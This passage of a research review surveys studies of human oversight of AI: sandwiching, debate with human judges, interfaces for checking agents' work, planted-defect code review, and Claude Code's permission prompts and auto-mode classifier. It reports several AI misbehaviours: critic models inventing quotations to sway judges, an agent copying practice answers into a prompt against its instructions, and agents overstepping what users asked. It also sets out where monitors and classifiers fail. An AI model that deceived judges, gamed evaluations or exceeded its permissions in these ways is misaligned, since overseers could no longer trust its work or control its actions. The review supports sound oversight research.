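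If participants had caught the model's errors by cross-examining it, one would expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from a simpler strategy, in which people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise went along with the model. The transcripts don't prove this, since hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and wrong answers. But some arithmetic shows that the strategy could have been enough to produce the gain.

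Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of four-option questions and guesses the rest. A model answers a share m correctly, and is equally accurate on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. Alone, the person scores k + (1 − k)/4. If they answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest, they score k + (1 − k)m, which is k(1 − m) higher than the model's score. They correct a share k of the model's errors, all on questions they could have answered without it.

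| | Share the person knows (k) | Person alone | Model alone (m) | Person who defers when unsure | Model errors per 1,000 questions | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 43% | 57% | 57% | 75% | 430 | 185 |
| Wider gap | 20% | 40% | 80% | 84% | 200 | 40 |
| Very wide gap | 2% | 27% | 95% | 95.1% | 50 | 1 |

The top row uses the scores Bowman's team measured on the exam questions for people alone and for the model asked directly. The predicted score for the two together is 75%, almost exactly what the team measured. Some of that agreement is probably luck, because real models tend to know the same easy facts as people, and this overlap would reduce the gain.

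In the bottom row the team has its highest score, yet 49 of every 50 errors go uncaught. Someone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that oversight had improved as the model got better. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, an imaginary method called OpenTrust in which the judge accepts whatever answer the model gives. Because current models are mostly truthful, OpenTrust would beat real oversight methods on accuracy whenever the judge is weak and the model strong, although it involves no oversight.

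One proposal is to measure how much a model gains by telling the truth. Suppose a judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 after hearing the model argue for it, but would have given the false answer 0.6 if the model had argued for that one. The model's advantage from honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. Under OpenTrust, the judge gives a probability of 1 to whichever answer the model argues for, so the advantage is zero. An interface study could apply the same idea by giving some reviewers sound work and others flawed work, with equally confident explanations, and comparing how often each group approves it.

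The deferring strategy can't explain the results of the reading task, because none of the participants knew the stories beforehand. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and outcome in this task. Participants could check the model's answers against the text in front of them, which may be a more durable kind of oversight than already knowing the answer.

### Questions that participants could not answer

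Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that participants would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with the help of gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an OpenAI model from March 2023. The researchers had picked the questions so that the model's direct answer was right 75% of the time. According to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants got 55% right before consulting the model, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. People who chatted with it got 69% right, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They got 73% right, which was not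 significantly different from the model's own score.

The arguments did help when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. They also examined the 72 conversations in which a participant ended up right although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model simply gave the right answer during the chat. In 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or did both. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work on a model that deceives competently, or on one whose mistaken beliefs are consistent with each other.

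In the main experiment, people had more time and an outside source. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants read an answer from gpt-4-0613, a model snapshot from June 2023, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then researched the question online for around 20 minutes. Half of them also received six research questions that the model wrote to help them check its answer.

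This guidance made no difference. People were right 73% of the time with it and 74% without it, while the model itself was right 75% of the time. In the first wave of participants, people with the guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%). That difference disappeared in the second wave, when participants earned a $15 bonus for each right answer and could take longer, but the second wave was smaller and its instructions differed in other ways too.

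The research also made people more confident in the model's wrong answers. One participant found nothing "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the answer was correct. Several others also took a failed search for contrary evidence as confirmation. The research still helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Poor guidance may explain part of this. For the cases where the model was wrong, experts thought only 39% of the research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what good guidance could do.

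Another ten people answered the questions with a search engine and no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two of them got about 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Reading the model's answer may have moved both strong and weak researchers towards the model's own score, but a group of ten is only weak evidence for this.

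Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on two-option questions with lay judges, and they say the results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Longer debates or expert judges might give better results. Their main model is also three and a half years old. A current model would get more of these questions right, so judges who deferred to it would be right more often, but its remaining errors would probably be harder to find.

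### When people improve on a better AI

The same difficulty appears in a much larger body of research, mostly on older and narrower kinds of AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, though the studies from 2022 and 2023 show no clear effect in either direction. By the same comparison, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content.

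The more important pattern for oversight is that the result depends on who is better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination usually beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the result worse than the AI's own. As models improve, they outperform people on more tasks, so an average over studies from 2020 to 2023 probably overstates what a person adds today.

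In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, researchers reexamined the same studies and objected that most gave people no chance to learn. People and AI worked together somewhat better in studies that told participants whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. Bowman's participants got feedback on every question, which might also have contributed to their success, although their accuracy rose by less than one point on average between the first and second half of the work. Giving such feedback requires somebody to know the right answer.

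*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found a benefit from involving people even though the AI was better overall. The team took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked whether each was factually accurate. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker with access to a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

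The AI fact-checker judged every sentence 50 times, and the researchers used the share of agreeing verdicts to measure its confidence. For the 280 sentences where this share was 62% or lower, the AI's accuracy fell to 60.5%, while people reached 71.3%. When the researchers gave those sentences to people and left the rest to the AI, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. That is about 30 more correct verdicts out of 1,918, and the gain depended entirely on knowing where the AI was weak. If a model was consistently wrong about a sentence, it would give the same wrong verdict all 50 times, so this method would not send the sentence to a person.

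Jain and colleagues then tested what to show people for the hard sentences, comparing nine versions of AI help with no help. Only one version clearly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed the search results and quotations the AI had found, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict.

Splitting the sentences by whether the AI was right shows why. People who saw the reasoning together with the verdict scored up to 86% when the AI was right, but did worse than people without help when it was wrong. People who saw only the evidence scored 79.3% when the AI was right, against 71.3% for people without help, and did no worse than that group when the AI was wrong. Another version showed the AI's case for each side, like the arguments in Recchia's preliminary experiment. It neither misled people nor helped them, and they may have ignored it.

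The combined system reached 91.3% when the human raters were shown evidence, compared with 89.3% for the comparison group. The difference probably slightly overstates how much the evidence display helped, because the comparison group did its rating in an earlier round and many of the raters in the later round had practised since then.

Practice had a large effect. In a third round with the same pool of raters, people without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%. Showing raters evidence no longer made a difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made them worse. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of assistance a "moving target". Irving and Askell had suggested that practice might make people better judges, and in this project raters improved enough that its earlier advice on what to show them no longer held.

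### Human judges and a recent model

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 507 people for several versions of an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known developments in science and technology. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about American policy on them in the 1970s.

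In the debate version, two copies of the model each defended one of the two statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison version, judges questioned a single copy that the researchers had told to defend either the true or the false statement. Accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

This gain, with a recent model, is real but modest. Judges were still wrong more than four times in ten after the debate. The comparison was also easy to beat, because the single adviser argued for a false answer half the time, whereas a debate always includes the true side. Recchia and colleagues used a harder comparison, in which the model gives its best answer. They knew of no published test in which people using an oversight method had beaten people who just consulted a leading model this way, and Carro's experiment doesn't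 provide one.

Two of the practical results could apply to the design of a review screen. First, combining judges' independent votes, weighted by each judge's confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve it. Second, judges in the debate and discussion groups were right 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, compared with 61.3% overall.

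Carro and colleagues also used AI models as judges, which tests whether artificial sandwiching is a fair substitute for using human judges. When the models had no implanted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A team using Gemma in place of human judges would have rejected a method that helps people.

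The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because most of them already knew the facts and had little to learn from a debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in tests without people that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That was true for the human judges in Carro's study, but may not have been for many of the AI judges. Either way, results from a weak model can help researchers choose which methods to test on people, but can't replace those tests.

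### Which results lasted

The best-known result, that a person chatting with a model does better than either alone, has not held up well. It disappeared when Recchia and colleagues used questions that people knew little about. They also used a newer model, but because both changed together, the model alone can't be blamed for the failure. The failure is consistent with the arithmetic of deferring to the model, in which the gain shrinks as the person knows less and the model knows more. The DeepMind study found a small gain again, but only after the researchers had identified the part of the work where people still did better than the model.

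People's tendency to rely on a displayed answer has proved more robust, appearing with OpenAI models from 2023 and with DeepMind's fact-checker, in different tasks and with different participants. It is also likely to get worse as models improve, because a model that is right 95% of the time deserves more trust than one that is right 75%, and its errors will be harder to notice. This gives people designing review screens now a good reason to show the source material first and hold back the verdict, and to check whether this still helps once reviewers have had some practice.

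Findings on debate are mixed. Short debates did not help people answer QuALITY questions in 2022. Later debates helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. One-round debates had no effect in the DeepMind study, while three-round debates helped in Carro's. Whether debate helps seems to depend less on the model's age than on whether it gives judges information they lack and can use.

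Sandwiching has held up better than any of these numbers, and researchers still use it five years after Cotra proposed it. Recchia and colleagues could challenge Bowman's explanation because his team shared its transcripts. Later studies have added better comparisons, such as the score a person would get by always agreeing with the model. Repeating that comparison with a newer model requires questions that the model still gets wrong.

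None of these experiments tested people against a model trained to persuade them. They used existing models, sometimes instructed to argue for a falsehood. Training a model against a judge can make it more deceptive. In some of the runs by Kenton and colleagues, the model playing the critic stopped checking the mathematics and instead invented quotations or falsely accused its opponent of misreading the question, and the AI judge was easily swayed. Nobody has yet shown whether human judges would resist such a critic. The human judges so far have also had a finished answer and several minutes to think about it, which someone overseeing a running agent often doesn't have.

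## Controlled tests of interfaces for supervising agents

An agent produces a trace of its actions as well as an answer, so its overseer has more to check than the overseer of a question-answering model. The mistake may be in a step that doesn't appear in the answer. In 2026 several teams built new ways to display agents' work and tested them in the laboratory. Most of the tests were small, and they mainly concerned work that the agent had already finished, so they provide little evidence about how well people intervene while an agent is running.

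### Three studies of one agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its screen lists the planned steps, each action and periodic summaries next to screenshots of the browser. The paper reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

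In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium if they visited four times a year. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. Six times the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right figure. Another participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

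The second study compared three types of summary of finished runs by an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. They took almost nine minutes per task with the specification and six and a half with the others. Each type of summary was tested on different tasks, so easier tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows a sensible order of steps but not whether the agent carried out each one properly.

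For the third study, the team built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, with links to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight of the agent's answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. The agent now ran on GPT-5, and half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% (35 correct judgments out of 48) with the old display to 77.1% (37 out of 48) with the new one. Based on the paper's averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The accuracy gain came from the right answers, since participants rejected two of them with the old display and none with the new one.

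Participants did catch errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report this as an effect of −0.65, or about two-thirds of the usual spread between measurements. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, so the difference could still be due to chance. More worryingly, when participants missed an error, their average confidence in their verdict was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, up from 3.6 with the old.

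The green ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the agent wrongly reported it as met. Software that produced the annotations could add its own mistakes. Participants could also use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

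### Interfaces that made people faster

Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) found much the same pattern with a different design in *HANSEL*. They examined 96 recorded runs of web agents and found that only a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their tool, also called HANSEL, picks out the pages the agent relied on and reopens them with the agent's searches and filters in place. Fourteen people used it to check answers, half of which were wrong. They worked faster and felt much more confident, but they corrected only 19 of 28 wrong answers, compared with 17 of 28 using an ordinary chat display with source links.

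Two other teams reported clear gains in accuracy as well as speed. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a screen for watching and steering several long-running agents, which appear as workers at desks in a pixel-art office. Each desk opens into a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline, its files and its terminal. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs of the Hermes agent, which ran on Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model. They used AgentGUI for one recording and Hermes's standard dashboard for another. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a linked diagram.

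| Interface | People | What they did | Seconds, old → new | Accuracy, old → new | Confidence out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification in Magentic-UI | 12 | Judged whether answers were right | 233 → 221 | 72.9% → 77.1% | 4.2 → 4.6 |
| HANSEL | 14 | Checked and corrected answers | 168 → 130 | 75.0% → 82.1% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Looked up facts in a trace | 145 → 90 | 80% → 93% | not reported |
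| VibeTrace | 20 | Answered multiple-choice questions about a trace | 100 → 44 | 76% → 95% | not reported |

(The times for HANSEL cover only the tasks that people got right.)

The tests in the bottom two rows measured an easier skill than overseers usually need. Participants were given a question, such as how the agent had spent its time or where an error arose, and looked for the answer, whereas an overseer usually has to think of the question first. The AgentGUI quiz also included hints about where to look. In one of the four AgentGUI recordings, the agent was supposed to write a better prompt for answering medical exam questions, but it copied the practice answers into the prompt, which its instructions prohibited. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. A faster lookup time does not show whether an overseer would have noticed this problem unprompted.

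No one tested how well people steer agents with AgentGUI either. Zhao and colleagues tested only its automatic manager, an AI model that audits an agent's work and sends the agent back to finish it. One audit raised the share of completed deliverables from 44% to 78% for one small model, but the scoring program checked only that the files existed.

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) gave eight developers a live map of the software project their agent was changing, and gave eight others only a chat window. Both groups understood the project about equally well afterwards, but the developers with the map trusted the agent less and found the work more mentally demanding.

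### Why people who ran tests still missed the defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how checking fails. The researchers asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it had a blatant defect that made the automatic checks fail. In the other two, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

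The study separates three kinds of oversight that people often treat as one. *Perceived oversight* is participants' own rating of how carefully and successfully they evaluated the work. *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly do to check it, such as reading code, running tests or questioning the agent. *Effective oversight* is whether they find and fix the planted defect.

Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

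But many of these checks could not have exposed the defect. One task was to add up a gym member's charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the code would return the full charge instead of zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 cases. In 40, participants tested a risk connected to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence that could reveal the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and they fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop came at the start, when participants did not work out what might be wrong. In five other cases, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread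 it.

Participants spent almost twice as long on the silent defects they fixed as on those they missed (10.8 minutes against 5.8), and a larger share of that time passed without typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their own thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. Self-ratings may therefore help detect when someone is being more careful than usual, even if they can't be used to tell who is careful.

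People were probably more diligent in the laboratory than they would be at work, because they knew researchers were recording them. Interviewing and observing working developers is a better way to learn about their ordinary habits. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also used test results as a shortcut.

### One session, four measures

These studies evaluate interfaces by speed, confidence, activity and errors caught. A single session can score well on three of these measures and fail on the fourth. Suppose a participant reviews two pieces of code, each with one planted error.

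She checks the billing code on a new review screen. She reruns the example, asks the agent to check its work, tests a cancelled charge and clicks through every requirement. Everything looks right, so she approves it after six minutes. For a member who paid $60 and got a full refund, the code would still give a total of $60, but she never tests that case.

She then uses the old screen to review code for a waiting list. The code should keep each person's earliest request but keeps whichever comes first in the file. She reads it for several minutes without touching the keyboard, then enters two requests out of order and sees the wrong result. She fixes the code and runs the test again.

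| Measure | Billing, new screen | Waiting list, old screen |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Confidence | 5 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |
| Checks performed | 4 | 2 |
| Planted error caught | No | Yes |

A company that recorded only the first three measures would conclude that the new screen was better. The last row suggests the opposite, but one session can't show which screen is better because the tasks differ. In the real study, the share of participants who fixed a silent defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. A fair comparison needs each defect to appear equally often on both screens.

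Errors caught is the measure closest to the harm that oversight is meant to prevent. It should be paired with the share of sound work that people wrongly reject, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. Speed measures how much time oversight takes. Confidence is useful mainly in comparison with errors caught, since a reviewer who is confident but wrong will not ask for a second opinion. Activity is the weakest sign of good oversight among the four. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends a similar set of measures for agents that act in the world, and adds how well people intervene and whether they recover from the failure. It warns against counting the presence of an approval button as oversight.

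### Planting errors in the next agent's work

To count missed errors, researchers need to know where the errors are. This is hard with ordinary agent actions because reviewers can disagree about which ones are errors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) asked reviewers which of 125 agent actions were too risky to run automatically. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so there was no undisputed answer key. Researchers who plant the errors themselves know in advance where they are.

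This is also why the method still works when the model changes. To repeat the billing test with a newer agent, researchers take its correct code, change it to ignore refunds, keep the agent's fluent explanation unchanged and recruit new participants. The result is comparable with the old one because the fault is the same. Dissanayake and colleagues do not name the model behind their agent, but this matters little for such comparisons.

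Studies that rely on an agent's natural mistakes become harder to run as agents improve. The recordings for HANSEL came from agents that got about 40% of their tasks right, so wrong answers were easy to find. If a newer agent were wrong once in 100 tasks, researchers would need about 2,400 tasks to collect the 24 errors used for each display in the Magentic-UI test. They could get the same number from 48 tasks by planting errors in half of them.

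Experimenters can also vary the errors to see how people react. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 577 people. Participants saw one, three or five errors in ten demonstrations of a diagram-drawing tool. The experimenters placed the errors in either the easiest or the hardest tasks, a cleaner pattern than any real model would produce by itself.

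Planting faults has limits that get worse as agents improve. Researchers won't think to plant every kind of fault, and some of those they do plant will be ones that a newer agent would never make. Catching these is an obsolete skill, so researchers need to add new faults regularly, while keeping some old ones for comparison. People who meet an error in every second task will also be more alert than people who meet one a month, so the catch rate in the laboratory is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Researchers should lower the share of faulty tasks when they can obtain the larger sample this requires.

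### Which findings are likely to transfer

Findings about a particular screen layout are the least likely to last. The runs in the HANSEL study averaged 12 steps, and the AgentGUI recordings lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, although AgentGUI is intended for agents that run for hours or days. A list of requirements may fit beside a question about ticket prices, but the list for a week of programming could have hundreds of entries. The general idea of linking a few claims to their evidence is more likely to last, since two teams found it useful in different forms, though the benefit was mostly speed.

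Findings about one type of agent should hold for as long as people use that type. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), eight participants described switching between an agent's written plan and its live screen, and often missing actions because the screen changed so quickly. That problem would disappear if agents stopped working through visible screens, but people's attention would still be limited. Unstated assumptions may also remain a problem after people stop using browser agents. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price, or only weekend prices. A more capable agent would still have to ask which one the user wanted, or the user would have to check.

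Findings about human judgment look the most durable. Across different agents and kinds of work, people accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable or because some checks had passed. This fits the question-answering experiments, in which people leaned towards whatever answer the model displayed. The exact rates will change, probably for the worse. In the silent-defect study, advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, but the less experienced were not correspondingly less confident. Comparing programmers of different skill is a rough substitute for widening the capability gap between people and agents, and the result suggests that the mismatch between confidence and performance grows with that gap. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so a larger study that deliberately varied skill would be more useful than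 another comparison of layouts.

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this finding about attention is too weak to rely on yet. If vigilance does fade that fast, rare failures will do little to keep overseers alert as agents become more reliable.

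### Do interfaces have little to offer?

A sceptic could read these results as a reason to stop this research. Skilled designers went through three rounds of studies, wrote the annotations by hand and tested the result on people who already used agents, yet participants caught no more errors than before. Field results are hardly better. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed success from changing the screens eight tutors used to oversee a learning assistant. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison in which the choice of oversight strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions people encountered than on how well they corrected them. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that coding agents have made human review redundant and should take it over, though it offers no new experiment.

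The small samples weaken this reading. The interval for the effect of the new Magentic-UI display on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which includes both moderate harm and a large benefit. A study would need roughly 140 wrong answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors caught from 54% to 70%, even if every judgment were independent, but this study had 24. Larger tests are feasible, since a study of permission prompts had 1,053 paid testers.

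Faster review can also prevent harm when there is more work than people can check. At HANSEL's pace, a reviewer gets through about 28 answers an hour instead of 21. If the catch rate stays the same, the reviewer finds nearly a third more errors in the same time. The gain disappears if reviewers spend the saved time on something else, or check less carefully because they feel more confident.

The sceptic has a stronger case about tidier traces. People using AgentGUI and VibeTrace found answers quickly once they had a question, but in 31 of the 71 silent-defect cases nobody tested a relevant risk. This suggests designing interfaces that help people decide what to test, for instance by marking the requirements that no check has covered. Dissanayake and colleagues propose this but did not try it. They found that participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51%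 in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Practice may account for some of that rise, but no new display in these studies produced a comparable increase in the number of errors people caught without being told where to look.

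## Permission prompts in a widely used coding agent

Unlike most of the displays in these laboratory studies, Claude Code's permission prompt has reached many users. Anthropic has published figures on how people responded to it. The company also tested the prompt in a large experiment and then stopped showing it by default.

### From asking every time to asking rarely

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code could at first read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) or used the network. Anthropic thought this would work because the typical user was a developer who could read such commands and judge the risk, but approval fatigue appeared within weeks.

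The company first tried to reduce the number of prompts. It added a sandbox, where most commands can run without approval because they can't reach the network or change files outside it. This cut prompts by 84%, but users had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. The company also added a plan mode, which let users approve a whole approach at once. Some users instead turned the prompts off by starting the program with a setting called "dangerously-skip-permissions".

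In March 2026 Anthropic released an optional auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Reading, searching and editing files inside the project need no review, since developers can usually undo the edits. Most other actions go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, it examines the action again with longer reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user gets permission prompts again.

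The second look makes auto mode less annoying but less strict. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real actions from its own staff, the share of harmless actions blocked fell from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier.

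At that point Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. But on August 14 it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In late October it began doing the same in most Claude apps, whose users are often not programmers. Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, lists auto mode as the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan. Users can still switch to manual approval, and the page warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety.

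### What users did with the prompts

According to Anthropic, users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August, up from the 93% it had reported in March. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules amounted to blanket permission, such as one that lets any Python program run.

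None of this proves that people were careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern routine commands. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve by default. One developer complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of a faster tool.

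Users rejected 39% of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives once per task and concerns the decisions that developers care about most. But rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a change, and a user may do it because the plan is clumsy rather than dangerous. The 39% therefore shows that people engage with plans, but not how many harmful plans they would catch, and Anthropic reports no test of that.

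Experienced users also seem to shift their attention rather than just withdraw it. Anthropic found that they auto-approved actions about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. The company doubts that interrupting will be enough, because users have to notice that the agent is drifting, and that gets harder as commands become more ambitious and several agents run at once.

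### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

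The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
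| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This fits what researchers have long known about monitoring and attention. Some of the decline could also reflect differences between people, since each tester saw only one dangerous command and those who click fastest may reach their fiftieth prompt soonest.

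Fatigue can't be the main explanation, though, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. If they had stayed as alert as they were at the beginning, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143. Even with fewer prompts, Anthropic's first remedy, testers would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

### What a person adds to the classifier

A cautious company might keep both checks and let either one block an action. In this experiment, that would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) instead of 937 (89.0%).

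The gain is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have stopped 13.6% of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 16. They stopped 6 (5.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 11%). Perhaps some of the commands looked more innocent than others to both people and the classifier.

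Those six catches would also require a lot of reading. Suppose, for illustration, that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. About one in 9,000 of the original commands would then be dangerous and missed by the classifier. A person who catches 5.2% of these would have to review roughly 175,000 commands to stop one. Nobody would stay attentive for that long, so the true number would probably be higher.

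How the two checks are connected matters far more than whether there are two of them.

| Who decides | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
| Either can block | 943 | 89.6% |
| Person can overrule the classifier's blocks | 137 | 13.0% |

The bottom row assumes that people would approve a blocked command as readily as they approved an ordinary prompt. That is too pessimistic if the software warns them, or if such requests are rare enough to stand out. But *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests that showing people fewer, better-chosen requests does not make them stricter. In its experiment, people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such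 as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. For one group, a model approved the actions it classified as safe and sent the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. This group approved 46% of those seven, compared with 40% in a group that had to decide on all 18 actions.

The prompts in Yan's study included no warning that a model had objected, and adding one would be an obvious improvement to test. Claude Code already needs prompts with this warning, because it returns to manual approval after repeated blocks. At that point the agent has tried several risky actions in a row, and the decision goes to a human, though humans did worse than the model in the experiment.

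### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, which is one in live use. The agent did harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

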